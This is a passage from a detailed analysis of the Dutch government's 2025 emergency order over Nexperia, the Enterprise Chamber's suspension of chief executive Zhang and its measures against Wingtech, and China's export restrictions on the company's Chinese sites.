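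Karremans has consistently denied this. In his letter of 14 October he wrote that he had acted without instructions from any country and without consulting one. In his answers to Kouwenhouven and colleagues he added that the American authorities had played no part in the decision. He said earlier talks with them had mainly concerned Dutch worries about how the Affiliates Rule would affect Nexperia, and had taken place well before the ministry had a fuller picture of Zhang's conduct. In the debate he denied that the Americans had put any pressure on him.

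The dates slightly support the minister's account, since he decided in principle on 25 September, four days before the rule came out. But if his officials had been discussing the rule with Washington, they knew that something like it was coming, so his decision could still have been a response to it. He is right that the two measures were not taken on the same day, but this does not prove that they were unrelated.

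The content of the order supports him better. Washington objected to Zhang and to Nexperia's Chinese ownership, and the order left both in place. An order meant to please the Americans would presumably have done more about at least one of them. But the Dutch state did support Zhang's suspension once the directors had asked the Enterprise Chamber for it.

Van der Lee's more modest explanation fits the published facts best. He thought the Americans had raised tension inside Nexperia, first by listing Wingtech and then by threatening to extend the restrictions to its subsidiary. Zhang at first seemed willing to accept changes that might protect the company. But according to DutchNews.nl, he later called the proposed reforms, which were eventually to include a stock market listing, "unacceptable" and set about reasserting control.

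If this is right, American pressure helped cause the conduct that Karremans responded to, without anyone in Washington having to ask him to act. His denials could then be true but narrower than they seem. He may not have consulted anyone about the order, but his government had been discussing Nexperia with Washington for months and with Beijing since July.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Karremans won't disclose what the two governments said about export controls or comment on the work of the intelligence services. If he had issued the order on 26 September, it would at least have come before the American rule. He hasn't publicly explained what happened in the five days between his decision and the order, apart from the contacts with cabinet members.

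### How the ministry weighed retaliation

Karremans says that his ministry estimated the likelihood of several possible Chinese reactions and took them into account in the order, which is why it left Nexperia's normal production and exports alone. He also tried to persuade Beijing that he was acting against one man's conduct, not against China, and the ambassador went straight to the Ministry of Commerce to explain this.

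These precautions made the order itself less likely to interrupt deliveries, but they offered no protection if the Chinese government chose to interrupt them. The ministry had thought China unlikely to do this in the way it did. Karremans told the Tweede Kamer that export control is a tool against the spread of weapons and that governments never use it against a single company.

This is too strong. The United States had put Wingtech on its export control list less than a year earlier. That measure restricted what Wingtech could buy, whereas China restricted what Nexperia could ship, but export controls aimed at a particular company were not new. Van der Lee thought even the type of reaction had been foreseeable, given the export controls the Americans had pressed for on ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. He also recalled how severely China had treated Lithuania in a dispute over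 Taiwan.

Most of Nexperia's chips passed through China, so an export stop would do serious damage. Even a one in ten chance of one would have given the ministry good reason to work out which customers would run short first and who could supply them instead.

There is no public sign that the ministry prepared for the disruption its order might cause. When Verouden and colleagues asked what it had done to soften any disruption, Karremans answered that it had considered the consequences and their likelihood, but that he couldn't go into detail because of confidential company information. The ministry can't have agreed any measures with other European governments beforehand, since they didn't know about the order. Asked which economic analysis had preceded the decision, Karremans described what Europe would have lost if he had done nothing. Such an analysis should also include the costs of acting.

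Secrecy didn't prevent retaliation either. China announced its restriction eight days before the order became public, so it wasn't responding to a public humiliation.

Karremans may still have been right to act against Zhang. A better forecast might well have led him to the same decision, because he believed that Europe was about to lose factories and knowledge for good. But it would have given him a reason to prepare for a shortage. When Van der Lee pressed him for one lesson, Karremans said that a government has to take less likely events into account as well.

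### What made the speed possible

The minister could act within twelve days probably mainly because his ministry had been dealing with Nexperia for almost two years. The Act and the small circle also helped.

When the reports arrived, officials already knew Nexperia and could compare Zhang's conduct with what the company had agreed to. According to CMS, Nexperia and the ministry had reached agreements on protecting information, know-how and intellectual property, and Nexperia had made commitments about its corporate organisation. These officials therefore saw a transfer of patents to a foreign company as a broken promise, whereas officials new to Nexperia might have seen it as ordinary business. People inside Nexperia who were worried about Zhang presumably also knew whom to call.

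Somebody at the ministry also had to think of using the Act. In the debate, Flach, of the orthodox Protestant party SGP, praised the official who had found the unused 1952 law. Karremans replied that the man was watching, but didn't say when he had found it. If it was during the talks, some of the legal work was already done by 18 September.

Dassen was more critical, arguing from the same history that a government that has to intervene in this way is already too late. After two years of talks and an American warning, the ministry still had no binding safeguards. This is a fair criticism of the talks, but it is less clear what Karremans could have ordered before September. Until there was evidence that Zhang was moving assets out, Karremans would have struggled to argue that an order was necessary.

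## What the order required and how it could be enforced

The ministry handed the order to Nexperia on 30 September, according to Karremans's *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris* (2025). Zhang was not at Nexperia's offices, but his absence did not prevent delivery because Karremans had addressed the order to the company. If a minister can't deliver an order to the holder of the goods, the 1952 text in the Staatsblad lets him leave it with the local mayor. The ministry did not publish the order, so outsiders know its content only from Karremans's descriptions and lawyers' summaries.

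### What Nexperia needed permission for

Loyens & Loeff describe the order most broadly, saying that Nexperia could change nothing about its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for a year. In his November letter, Karremans described it more mildly, as a power to stop decisions that could harm the company's production capacity, knowledge or continuity. In the December debate, he told the Tweede Kamer that Nexperia had to ask his permission for every decision.

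These versions are consistent if the order prohibited changes in general and Karremans meant to refuse permission only for harmful ones. Taken literally, though, a ban on any change would have been unworkable, because a chipmaker with factories on two continents hires operators and replaces pumps every day, and no ministry could approve all of that in writing. The Act lets a minister avoid this problem by prohibiting only the changes that the order describes, rather than all changes to a good. Karremans also exempted regular production, but the line between regular business and a strategic change isn't obvious. For instance, Zhang's $200 million order for wafers from his own company was formally an ordinary purchase of raw material, but it was one of the things that had alarmed the court.

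Personnel is the oddest item on the list, because people are not goods. Karremans could perhaps have argued that dismissing engineers changes how a company uses its machines and know-how. He certainly had practical reasons to include staff, since Zhang had been trying to remove research employees and fellow directors, and the order would have been much weaker without people in Nijmegen who were willing to obey it.

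The rules on production and exports also needed care. The government's first public statement, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025), described the goods at stake as Nexperia's finished and semi-finished products. But semi-finished products include wafers from Hamburg, which have to go to Asia before anyone can use them, so an order that kept them where they were would by itself have stopped the company's deliveries. The November letter is more plausible on this point. In it, Karremans wrote that the order protected the means of production, and that he had designed it to allow, and in fact require, regular production in every factory and all exports to continue.

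So Nexperia could ship wafers to Dongguan as before, but needed permission to ship the machines that made them.

The 1952 text sets no maximum term, so Karremans presumably chose the one-year limit himself to keep the measure proportionate. When he suspended the order in November, he kept one duty in force, which required Nexperia to inform him if it moved means of production or knowledge between its own sites.

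### The supervisors

According to the decree appointing the supervisors, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken chose its economic security supervision department because it already worked on economic security issues involving companies, which the minister's orders would usually concern. The department screened investments and checked whether the owners of unlisted Dutch companies were subject to sanctions against Russia and Belarus.

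The ministry backdated the decree to 1 August 2025, seven weeks before the first reports about Zhang. Some backdating was necessary because the decree would otherwise have taken effect on 2 October, two days after the order. But the explanatory note gives no reason for going back as far as August. The date may relate to a reorganisation of the department that year, or it may mean officials had been thinking about the Act for longer than the minister's timeline suggests.

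The ministry's investment screening office, Bureau Toetsing Investeringen (BTI), monitored compliance at Nexperia and could report to the minister, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag BTI 2025*. The office handled 91 investment cases that year. Its officials were well qualified to spot a suspicious contract or a change of ownership, but probably less qualified to notice that a process recipe had left a laboratory. The Act's 1952 text lets supervisors bring other people when they enter a site, so they could have taken a chip engineer.

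The supervisors' right to inspect documents and enter premises has few exceptions. People with a professional duty of secrecy, such as lawyers, can withhold papers covered by that duty, and supervisors need a minister's written authorisation to enter a home against the occupant's will. But inspectors mostly find things that have already happened, so the ministry relied on someone inside the company to ask for permission beforehand, or to warn it that a colleague was about to go ahead without permission.

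### From Nijmegen to the factories

Karremans set out how the order was supposed to work partly in the debate and partly in written answers two weeks later. Put together, his account has five steps:

1. The order binds the Dutch companies at the top of the group, Nexperia Holding B.V. and Nexperia B.V., and everyone who works for them.
2. The directors of the holding company use its control over the subsidiaries to make the foreign factories comply.
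3. A director who goes ahead with a prohibited change without permission risks prosecution, and so do colleagues who help.
4. If a change happens anyway, officials can intervene themselves, and a court can reverse the transaction.
5. Germany and the United Kingdom help to supervise the factories on their territory and to keep the machines there.

The penalties explain why the third step might work. As enacted in 1952, the Act punished a deliberate breach with up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 100,000 guilders, and a negligent one with up to six months or 10,000 guilders. If a company broke an order, prosecutors were to pursue whoever gave the instruction or was actually in charge. Parliament has amended the Act since then, so today's penalties may differ, but Karremans still spoke of "serious criminal consequences". The prospect of a criminal record might well deter a finance director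 in Nijmegen, whereas a fine alone would hardly have deterred the managers of a company with $2 billion in revenue.

Under the 1952 text, a minister can also act without waiting for a prosecutor. He can prevent or undo a breach at the offender's expense, using the offender's equipment and vehicles, and the offender's staff must help. Except in urgent cases, he must first send a written warning. He can then recover the costs without a court judgment. If someone had crated up laboratory equipment in Nijmegen for shipment to China, officials could in principle have made Nexperia's technicians unpack it and charged the company for the work.

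A Dutch minister can order a Dutch company to leave its machines in Hamburg where they are, but he can't send Dutch officials into the factory there to enforce the order. He has to ask the German government for help. Karremans told the Tweede Kamer that such cooperation is very effective and can stop machines from leaving a country. That seems likely for wafer equipment, which is bulky, takes time to dismantle and has to pass through customs. But the Dutch Act gives German customs officers no powers, so they would have needed a ground in German law for holding the machines. Germany had a strong reason to look for one, because its car industry depended on the plant.

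Such help was unlikely in China, where the Dongguan packaging plant was located. The order depended entirely on the second step there, the holding company's control over its subsidiaries.

### The driver who turns left

An order carried out through a company's directors depends on how reliable those directors are. In his written answers to Oualhadj, *Vragen van het lid Oualhadj (D66) aan de Minister van Economische Zaken*, Karremans (2025) acknowledged that the board's cooperation was very important. Yet he wanted to stop the chief executive, and the Act gave him no power to remove a director.

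In the debate, Karremans explained this by comparing Nexperia to a car with Zhang as the driver. He knew that Zhang wanted to turn left, so he imposed a rule that the car had to keep going straight. If Zhang turned left anyway, a penalty would follow, and the minister could try to recover whatever had gone. Only the Enterprise Chamber could make Zhang get out and put someone else behind the wheel.

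Dassen asked what would happen if the driver turned the wheel hard to the left anyway. Karremans answered that parliament passes laws like this all the time, forbidding something and attaching a penalty, and that most people obey to avoid punishment. He conceded that he could not dismiss a director without nationalising the company, and that assets moved to China would be hard to retrieve.

Grinwis was still uneasy because he thought the minister had issued a far-reaching order with large diplomatic risks without being sure it would work if Zhang simply persisted. Karremans repeated that Zhang needed other people's help, and added that nobody had taken any further step to transfer assets in the period between the order and Zhang's suspension.

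The absence of transfers is weak evidence that the order worked, because the court suspended Zhang within a day or two, and he might have done nothing in that time even without the order. A month without transfers under the order alone would have been much stronger evidence.

A Dutch prison sentence is also a smaller threat to someone who can stay in China than to a colleague who lives near Nijmegen, and Van der Lee pointed out that the man running the company wasn't in the Netherlands. The order could therefore restrain Zhang mainly by deterring the people he needed, so its effect depended heavily on whether he still needed them.

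Van der Lee and Karremans disagreed about whether Zhang had already dismissed the European directors. Van der Lee had heard from Nexperia that he had. Karremans, reading from a note his officials had passed him, said that Zhang had planned the dismissals but had not carried them out. If Karremans is right, the order arrived while there were still directors who could refuse to cooperate. If Zhang had replaced them first, the threat of prosecution would have fallen on people he had chosen.

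The state attorney seems to have had doubts about relying on the order. Kops, of the far-right PVV, read out a passage from the press in which the attorney urged the Enterprise Chamber to act quickly, because crucial processes, goods and knowledge might otherwise leave Europe at very short notice. The order was already in force by then. Karremans denied that the attorney's letter showed any doubt and said that he would have withdrawn the order long before if there had been any. He said he supported Zhang's suspension because it would remove the source of the danger. He also told Oualhadj that he had not known in advance that the order would need a court's help.

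Karremans probably expected the order to make a transfer harder and slower, and knew that it might not prevent one. If he had been confident that the order alone would restrain Zhang, he would have had less need to hurry the court, though he could have believed in the order and still wanted a better measure.

### A patent transfer on a Friday evening

Suppose nobody had gone to court. On Friday 3 October, three days after the order, a Nexperia director signs a contract transferring an invention to a Chinese firm. Nexperia holds Dutch, German and Chinese patents on the invention. The director also sends the buyer the engineers' notes on how to make the product.

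If the contract needs a second signature, the plan may well fail on Friday evening, because the second director knows about the order and would risk prosecution by signing. The order works in this situation, which is the one Karremans had in mind.

If one signature is enough, or the second director is on Zhang's side, no official is there to stop the deal. The supervisors learn of it when someone tells them, perhaps over the weekend or weeks later. They can then demand the contract, and Karremans can insist that Nexperia undo the deal. Prosecutors can open a case against the director, but if he is in China, they will probably never get him before a Dutch judge.

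The state can also ask a court to reverse the transfer. It would first have to persuade the judges that the Act covers a sale at all, which no court had ever decided. If the state won, the result would depend on where each asset was:

| Asset | Chance of getting it back |
|---|---|
| Dutch patent | Good: a Dutch court can decide who owns it |
| German patent | Fair: it exists only under German law, so European courts can still deal with it |
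| Chinese patent | Poor: a Chinese court would have to give effect to a Dutch emergency order |
| Engineers' notes | Practically none: the buyer has read and copied them |

European patents would probably be easier to retrieve than Karremans suggested when he used patents as an example of assets that would be hard to recover. A patent is a right in a particular country and stays there when its owner changes. Patents are also public, so the buyer learns little from them that it couldn't have read before, and the serious loss is the know-how. Karremans did say that only some assets would be difficult to recover, which is consistent with this example.

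If Nexperia's chief executive signed a sale that the owner supported, the order would make that sale a potential crime and allow the state to go to court itself, without waiting for Nexperia's directors to do so. Without the order, the state would have no obvious ground for challenging the sale.

### Whether the state took control

Evertiq's *Dutch government takes control of Nexperia* (2025) has a headline typical of the first reports, although the article describes only the use of the Act and the reasons for it. Karremans objected to this wording in the November letter, writing that the order was expressly not a takeover, that it made the state a supervisor, and that reports of the Netherlands having assumed "control or power" over Nexperia were wrong. Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures uses both descriptions. Its entry is titled *Government places semiconductor producer Nexperia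 under ministerial oversight due to governance shortcomings*, but the database classifies the measure as a "corporate control order".

Karremans is right that the order was not a takeover in the usual sense. The state acquired no shares, appointed no directors and had no claim to the profits. Under the order alone, Wingtech still owned Nexperia and Zhang still ran it. Karremans could refuse a plan to close the Hamburg site, but he couldn't make the board carry out a plan of his own.

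He could, however, veto the company's important decisions. Competition lawyers call this negative control, meaning the power to block a company's strategic decisions but not to impose any. The order went slightly further by also requiring production to continue. If Nexperia had disobeyed, officials could have used the company's own staff and equipment to undo the breach, which would have meant giving instructions inside the company.

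The word "supervisor" also understates how much control the owner lost. A supervisor normally checks whether a company follows rules that also apply to others, but Karremans made a rule for a single company and decided himself when to allow exceptions. Wingtech kept its shares but could no longer close, move or reorganise its own factories without a Dutch minister's consent. Oualhadj asked whether Karremans had considered that China might see this as nationalisation in all but name. Karremans answered that he had recognised the sensitivity beforehand and had therefore informed Beijing as soon as possible.

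Dutch officials could stop others from running Nexperia as they liked, but they were not running it themselves, so the headline was defensible only in the first sense. Part of the confusion came from the timing. When the order became public on 12 October, the Enterprise Chamber had already suspended Zhang and placed nearly all of Wingtech's votes with an administrator. Readers heard about the order and the court's measures at about the same time and attributed both to the government. By then, only the remaining managers and the court-appointed officials could direct the company, and Karremans had no power to give them instructions beyond what the order already required.

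## The Enterprise Chamber: removing the chief executive and the owner's votes

Karremans couldn't remove Zhang, but the other directors could ask a court to do it. On 1 October 2025, the day after the order, some of them petitioned the Enterprise Chamber in Nexperia's name. The Dutch lawyer Hennis (2025) writes in *Nexperia* that they asked the court to suspend Zhang, appoint an independent director and transfer Wingtech's shares to an independent administrator. The court granted practically all of these requests within a week.

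### How an inquiry works

The inquiry procedure is an ordinary part of Dutch company law. Duynstee and de Smet (2021), in *Beschikkingen OK*, count 113 petitions in 2020 and 124 the year before. Under the Dutch Civil Code, a company can request an inquiry into its own affairs. Shareholders with a large enough stake and trade unions with members at the company can also request one. The advocate general at the court of appeal, a public prosecutor, can do so for reasons of public interest. A minister cannot request an inquiry, but the state can join a case as an interested party once someone else has started it.

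The court orders an investigation if it sees well-founded reasons to doubt that management is sound. This is a fairly low bar, because the applicant only has to raise serious doubts and the investigators then establish the facts. Some companies can't wait for the investigators to finish, so the court can also take immediate measures, such as suspending a director or transferring shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal explains that these measures must be necessary for the company, its business or the investigation. They can last until the proceedings end. The court can take them before deciding whether to order an investigation if it provisionally sees well-founded reasons for doubt, as it did at Nexperia.

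| Stage | What the court decides | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | Whether this applicant may apply | 1 October 2025 |
| Immediate measures | Whether the company needs protection in the meantime | October 2025; kept in February 2026; more added in November 2026 |
| Investigation | Whether there are well-founded reasons to doubt sound management | Ordered on 11 February 2026 |
| Finding | Whether the investigators' report shows mismanagement | Still to come in November 2026 |
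| Final measures | Whether to dismiss directors or annul decisions, for example | Still to come in November 2026 |

An owner can lose its votes within days, on the judges' provisional opinion, and then wait a year or more for a ruling on whether anyone mismanaged the company. If the court finds mismanagement, it can even dissolve the company, but the Civil Code lets it transfer shares only temporarily.

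### A suspension without a hearing

The court granted the directors' request within hours, before Zhang or Wingtech knew about it. According to Hennis, it had never before taken immediate measures without hearing the other side. In his November letter, Karremans called the measures part of the court's regular practice. The court does regularly order suspensions and share transfers, but initially imposing them without hearing the other side was not regular practice.

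Accounts differ on the dates of the first rulings and the share transfer. According to Just Auto, Wingtech's appeal dates the first rulings to 1 October, while Grinwis told parliament that the suspension came two days after the order. Hennis thinks the share transfer was part of the first decision, but Nexperia mentions it only in connection with the 7 October ruling.

The judges explained why they had acted so quickly in a later ruling, which Hennis summarises. They thought the American export restrictions and the minister's order had put Nexperia's business in immediate danger, and that the company might lose crucial knowledge and not survive. They wanted to "freeze" the situation for a few days until they could hear everyone.

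Hennis sees a possible conflict with the right to a fair hearing, and with the right to property if shares change hands. His objection has some force, because the judges had heard only one side, which included people Zhang was trying to get rid of. But Zhang's lawyers could respond at a hearing on 6 October. A suspension of less than a week is also easy to reverse, unlike a transfer of know-how to another company.

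At first the court also imposed complete secrecy on everyone involved, so that Nexperia, Zhang and the minister could look for a solution in peace. Wingtech then published the outcome on its WeChat channel, and the judges lifted the secrecy order for all parties because they no longer thought it tenable. They presumably did this on 13 October. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* lists three rulings that month, the last on that date, and according to Karremans the proceedings stopped being confidential the same day.

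### The findings about Zhang

After the hearing, the court gave two reasons to doubt that Nexperia's management was sound. The first was Zhang's conflict of interest over the $200 million wafer purchase.

IO+'s *Nexperia funds misused to prop up CEO's China venture* identifies the seller as WingSkySemi, a modern wafer factory in Shanghai that belonged to Zhang and was not part of the Wingtech group. The factory was in financial trouble in 2025 because it had too few customers. Nexperia needed only $70–80 million of wafers that year, so at least $120 million of the order, about 6% of Nexperia's 2024 revenue, was surplus. According to Hennis, the judges found that Nexperia couldn't have used the products and that Zhang was trying to cover his factory's losses.

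Dutch law bars directors from taking part in decisions where they have a conflicting personal interest. Even a sensible order placed with WingSkySemi would therefore have needed approval from directors who had nothing to gain from it. Zhang instead tightened his control over Nexperia's money by revoking the banking powers of three finance officials on 4 September, two weeks before the ministry received its first reports.

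The second reason was governance. Nexperia had promised the Dutch state that it would set up a supervisory board with decision-making powers, but hadn't done so. This mattered commercially because the board was meant to ease foreign worries about Nexperia. According to minutes in the ruling, reported by DutchNews.nl, the United States warned in June that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed.

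The judges also objected to Zhang's treatment of his European managers. Hennis writes that Zhang had dismissed a fellow director and several key managers just before the petition. In its more careful summary of the February ruling, the court says that Zhang had restricted managers' powers and announced their dismissal. This supports Karremans over Van der Lee on whether the dismissals had already gone through.

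### How control changed hands

Suspending Zhang would have achieved little by itself, because Wingtech could have used its votes to replace the directors who had gone to court. The judges therefore transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. They also appointed a non-executive director with a casting vote. The administrator is Arnold Croiset van Uchelen and the director is Guido Dierick (Saha, 2025, *Wingtech invites Nexperia custodians to China amid ongoing control dispute*).

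Yuching still owns all the shares, but the court left it the vote on only one, so it will lose any vote against the administrator. The court left it that share's vote so that it could attend general meetings and see the information that shareholders receive.

In October 2025 Nexperia listed Dierick and its chief legal officer, Ruben Lichtenberg, as the statutory directors of the two Dutch companies at the top of the group. If they are the only two directors, Dierick's casting vote lets him overrule Lichtenberg on any board decision. People who had worked under Zhang continued to run everyday business. The finance chief, Stefan Tilger, became interim chief executive, and Achim Kempe remained chief operating officer.

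The court could act so quickly partly because it left the European managers in place and changed who had final authority over them, so it didn't have to find anyone who knew how to run a chip company. This worked for the companies in Nijmegen, but the officials soon lost control of the Chinese subsidiaries.

### The state's part in the case

The ministry didn't start the case, but the state and Nexperia's works council both joined it as interested parties. Karremans wrote in November that the state had joined because of the order, to explain it and the public interests at stake.

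The state attorney's letter supported the suspension and asked the judges to act quickly. In the Tweede Kamer, Dassen reminded the minister that he had earlier said he was not involved in the procedure, which seemed hard to reconcile with the letter. Other members had already asked in written questions what role the ministry had played in the court's decision to suspend Zhang (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

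Karremans maintained that the court's measures and his order were legally separate. Nexperia likewise called them "not mutually dependent", and the court said in February that the order had played no role in its decision that month. This seems legally right, because the judges could have suspended Zhang without the order, and he remained suspended after Karremans suspended it.

Nexperia's broken promises to the state were part of the case against Zhang, and in October the judges cited the government's order to explain why they hadn't waited for a hearing. Wingtech's complaint about the state's influence, which it took to the Dutch Supreme Court, is therefore plausible, though the judges may still have been right about Zhang.

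### Whether the order was still needed

If the court could remove Zhang within two days, the minister's order may have been unnecessary. Grinwis told the Tweede Kamer that the court had in effect carried out the order for the minister. Karremans replied that he couldn't count on the court. The order may also have influenced the directors and the judges, so the court might not have acted the same way without it.

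The directors had probably prepared their petition before 30 September, since it is hard to put together a case against a chief executive overnight. They might well have filed it without the order, but the threat of prosecution gave them another reason to file.

The state could also have brought the case itself, through the advocate general. But the Civil Code normally requires the advocate general to send the board written objections first and give it time to respond, which would have warned Zhang.

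A bigger problem for Van der Lee's proposal to let the court go first is that the judges acted without a hearing partly because of the order. Without the order, they might still have skipped the hearing, since the American rule also threatened the company. But they might have called one first, which would have given Zhang several days' notice while he was still in charge.

Karremans's worry that the directors might drop their case is a less convincing reason for keeping the order. They could presumably still have dropped the case on 19 November, when he suspended the order. Yet he wrote in a letter that day that the court's measures strengthened his confidence that the public interest was safe for as long as they lasted. By then he also had diplomatic reasons to give up the order. But if he could rely on the court's measures in November, he could largely have relied on them in October.

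His distinction between the company's interest and the public's is more convincing. Hennis notes that the Enterprise Chamber is especially willing to intervene when a case affects society, so the two interests may differ little in practice. But the court-appointed officials have to serve Nexperia, and they might, for example, prefer an investor from outside Europe who offers good terms when the Dutch government would rather have a European one.

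The order was therefore most useful in its first two days, when it may have deterred transfers and probably helped persuade the judges to act quickly.

### Zhang's and Wingtech's defence

The court held a public hearing on 14 January 2026 to decide whether to order an investigation. Zhang didn't attend. According to ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026), his and Wingtech's lawyers described him as a successful businessman who was trying to guide Nexperia through geopolitical trouble. They said that the Dutch government's move had blindsided Wingtech, and asked the judges not to order an investigation. Nexperia's lawyer responded by pointing to how Wingtech and Yuching had behaved since October.

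The geopolitical trouble was real. In its summary, the court notes that Zhang changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions, though it criticises him for doing so without internal consultation. The risk that American rules would cut Nexperia off from other suppliers could justify buying some wafers in Shanghai, but it would not explain buying so many more than the company needed, or wafers it couldn't use. Van Gerven's reading of the October ruling is much less favourable to Zhang, and concludes that he bet the company's future on keeping it under Chinese control.

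Saha reports that Wingtech also accused the judges of exceeding their remit and giving too much weight to what Nexperia's own managers told them. The managers did have a personal stake, since some of them stood to lose their jobs. But the natural remedy for that is an independent investigation, which Wingtech's lawyers had argued against.

Wingtech appealed to the Supreme Court on procedural grounds on 26 November 2025. It argued that the Enterprise Chamber's first decisions, taken "in a single day", were flawed, partly because of the Dutch state's role. The Supreme Court can consider this kind of complaint because it reviews points of law and procedure, though it doesn't re-examine the facts. A victory might not have restored Wingtech's votes, because the Enterprise Chamber confirmed the measures after hearings in October and January. The measures were still in force in November 2026.

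### The investigation

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept all its measures in place. Its main finding about Zhang was that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also saw signs that he had abandoned the agreements with the ministry. The wording was milder than in October, when the judges wrote of conduct bordering on recklessness, and the chamber still did not find mismanagement.

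The investigation extends beyond Zhang's time in office to the rift that opened after October between the Chinese part of the company and the rest, which had disrupted production and put deliveries at risk. Nexperia emphasised Wingtech's actions in its account of the ruling, but the court didn't say in its summary who caused the rift, so the European managers and the court-appointed officials may have to answer questions too.

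The judges kept Zhang out because they believed Nexperia needed decisive managers whom the dispute didn't hold back. The situation "primarily calls for stability", they wrote in a passage quoted by the journalists Sterling and Meijer. This is a sensible reason for interim measures, but it means that the longer the conflict goes on, the stronger the case for withholding Wingtech's votes from the company, even if the investigators end up criticising both sides.

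Wingtech promised to "exhaust all legal means" to regain full control, according to Li (2026) in *China's Wingtech voices 'disappointment' over Dutch court ruling in Nexperia case*. In a statement of 29 May, Nexperia (2026) reported that the court had widened the investigation at Yuching's request. Yuching had also asked a court in Arnhem to question senior Nexperia executives as witnesses. At a hearing the same day, Nexperia called the request a "fishing expedition" and argued that the investigators were already covering the same topics and people.

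The court had expected to appoint two investigators and warned that an investigation often takes more than six months. The investigation was apparently still under way nine months later, since in November the judges told Wingtech to withdraw a demand, made in a Chinese lawsuit, that the Enterprise Chamber end it. The investigators will give their report to the parties and the court, but it will stay private unless the court decides otherwise. Someone must then ask the judges to find mismanagement before the judges can take final measures.

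### Fines for obstructing the officials

By the autumn of 2026, Nexperia wanted protection from its owner as well as its former chief executive. It asked the Enterprise Chamber for more measures, and the court granted some of them on 11 November. According to Nexperia's account, reported by Evertiq, the judges thought Wingtech was undermining their earlier rulings and trying to weaken the court-appointed officials, which they called an "abuse of law".

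The new measures apply to Wingtech, Yuching, Nexperia's Chinese unit, Zhang and individual Wingtech leaders. According to Wingtech's stock exchange filing, the company has to:

- withdraw two claims from its lawsuit in Dongguan within seven days, one against the investigation and one for all the shares in Nexperia B.V., free of charge, if the investigation goes ahead;
- refrain from using a Dongguan court ruling of 2 November to stop Nexperia from selling patents or other assets;
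- stop obstructing Nexperia's financing, licensing, expansion and partnerships, including those with Tata Electronics and Polar Semiconductor;
- let the officials approach possible investors, and not talk to those investors itself without the officials' written consent.

Most of these obligations carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million for each obligation and €300 million in total. Wingtech would reach the limit for a single obligation after 20 days of violating it. The €300 million limit is roughly equal to Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which Yicai Global puts at CNY 2.1 billion. Wingtech's shares fell 8.6% on 16 November, the day after it announced the ruling.

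Wingtech said it would appeal. In Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), the company describes the ruling as a cross-border anti-suit injunction, an order from a court in one country that stops someone from suing in another. Wingtech argues that such an order has no effect in China and that the ruling lacks a factual basis. It also says it has shown the utmost restraint and kept Nexperia operating normally.

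Part of the ruling can fairly be called an "anti-suit injunction" because the judges ordered a Chinese company to drop claims before a Chinese court. They had some justification, since the company was using one of those claims to try to stop their own investigation. The company's claim of restraint is harder to accept because it was also demanding all of Nexperia's shares without payment.

The fines may be difficult to collect in China, but the Dutch courts can reach Wingtech's interest in Nexperia. The ruling also binds Yuching, which owns the shares. Under Dutch law such penalties go to the party that asked for them, in this case Nexperia, so unpaid fines could in theory lead to a forced sale of shares. Wingtech has warned that anyone who helps to breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable under Chinese law, which could worry a manager or investor with business in China.

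### The officials' plans for the ownership

The court's measures end with the proceedings at the latest, and Yuching would then get its votes back. Dierick and Croiset van Uchelen think returning control to Wingtech would put Nexperia's survival at serious risk because of export controls and other policies in several major countries. If they are right, Nexperia needs a different ownership structure before the case ends.

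On 12 November 2026 the two officials announced that they would gauge investors' interest in a majority or minority stake. They said the Enterprise Chamber considered this within their powers, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* (2026). They also wanted to consult customers and financing partners.

Wingtech had published a more specific version eight days earlier. According to its filing, the officials had written to it with a preferred plan called "Two Circles". Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else, which outside investors would control. Wingtech rejected the plan as expropriation but remained open to talks. *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Wingtech also accuses the officials of discriminating against Chinese investors.

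The officials replied that Wingtech had misrepresented confidential discussions. They denied wanting to expropriate Wingtech, and said that they had not decided to reduce its stake and were not currently preparing to sell a majority or trying to divide the company. These denials are narrow. Someone who asks investors about a majority stake is at least considering a sale, and the officials didn't mention the Two Circles plan by name or deny proposing it.

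It is also unclear how they could carry out such a plan without Wingtech's consent, since the share transfer is only temporary. The administrator could perhaps vote to issue new shares to an investor, which would shrink Yuching's stake without a sale of its existing shares. But Yuching couldn't easily undo that after getting its votes back, and Wingtech would have good grounds to argue that a temporary measure had permanently deprived it of the company. Permission to look for investors doesn't settle whether the judges would allow such a share issue.

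## China's export restrictions and the suspension of the order

On Saturday 4 October 2025, two days before the Enterprise Chamber heard Zhang's lawyers, Dutch and Chinese officials held talks about Nexperia. According to Karremans's timeline, the Chinese side announced an export control measure that applied only to Nexperia and took effect the same day. China was in the middle of a week-long national holiday, which suggests that officials in Beijing considered the matter urgent.

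### How a licence requirement stopped deliveries

The measure covered Nexperia's sites in China. Karremans wrote in his letter of 19 November that the Chinese government had told him these sites now needed a licence to deliver to customers. Nexperia had put it more bluntly in October, saying that its Chinese unit and that unit's subcontractors could no longer export certain finished components and sub-assemblies. Both descriptions are accurate if exports required a licence and hardly anyone had one yet.

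The measure affected only chips leaving China, so Nexperia could still send wafers to Dongguan. The Dutch order did not hold up shipments either. Nexperia said it was "positive that day-to-day operations can continue" under the order (Evertiq, *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked*, 2025).

A licence requirement doesn't have to stop trade if officials issue licences quickly. Karremans blamed the shortage on long processing times and uncertainty about the procedure. Suppose a company that makes window controls keeps three weeks' stock of a Nexperia transistor, and a licence takes six weeks. It will have no transistors for three weeks even if the Chinese ministry approves every application. Because it can't count on approval, it will start rationing at once and buy whatever it can find elsewhere, which makes the shortage worse for other buyers. If a window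 control uses ten chips, the company can't finish one with licences for only nine.

Carmakers were in an even weaker position because they usually buy finished components, such as window controls, and let the supplier choose the transistors. A carmaker may therefore not know which of its parts depend on Nexperia's Dongguan plant.

### The shortage

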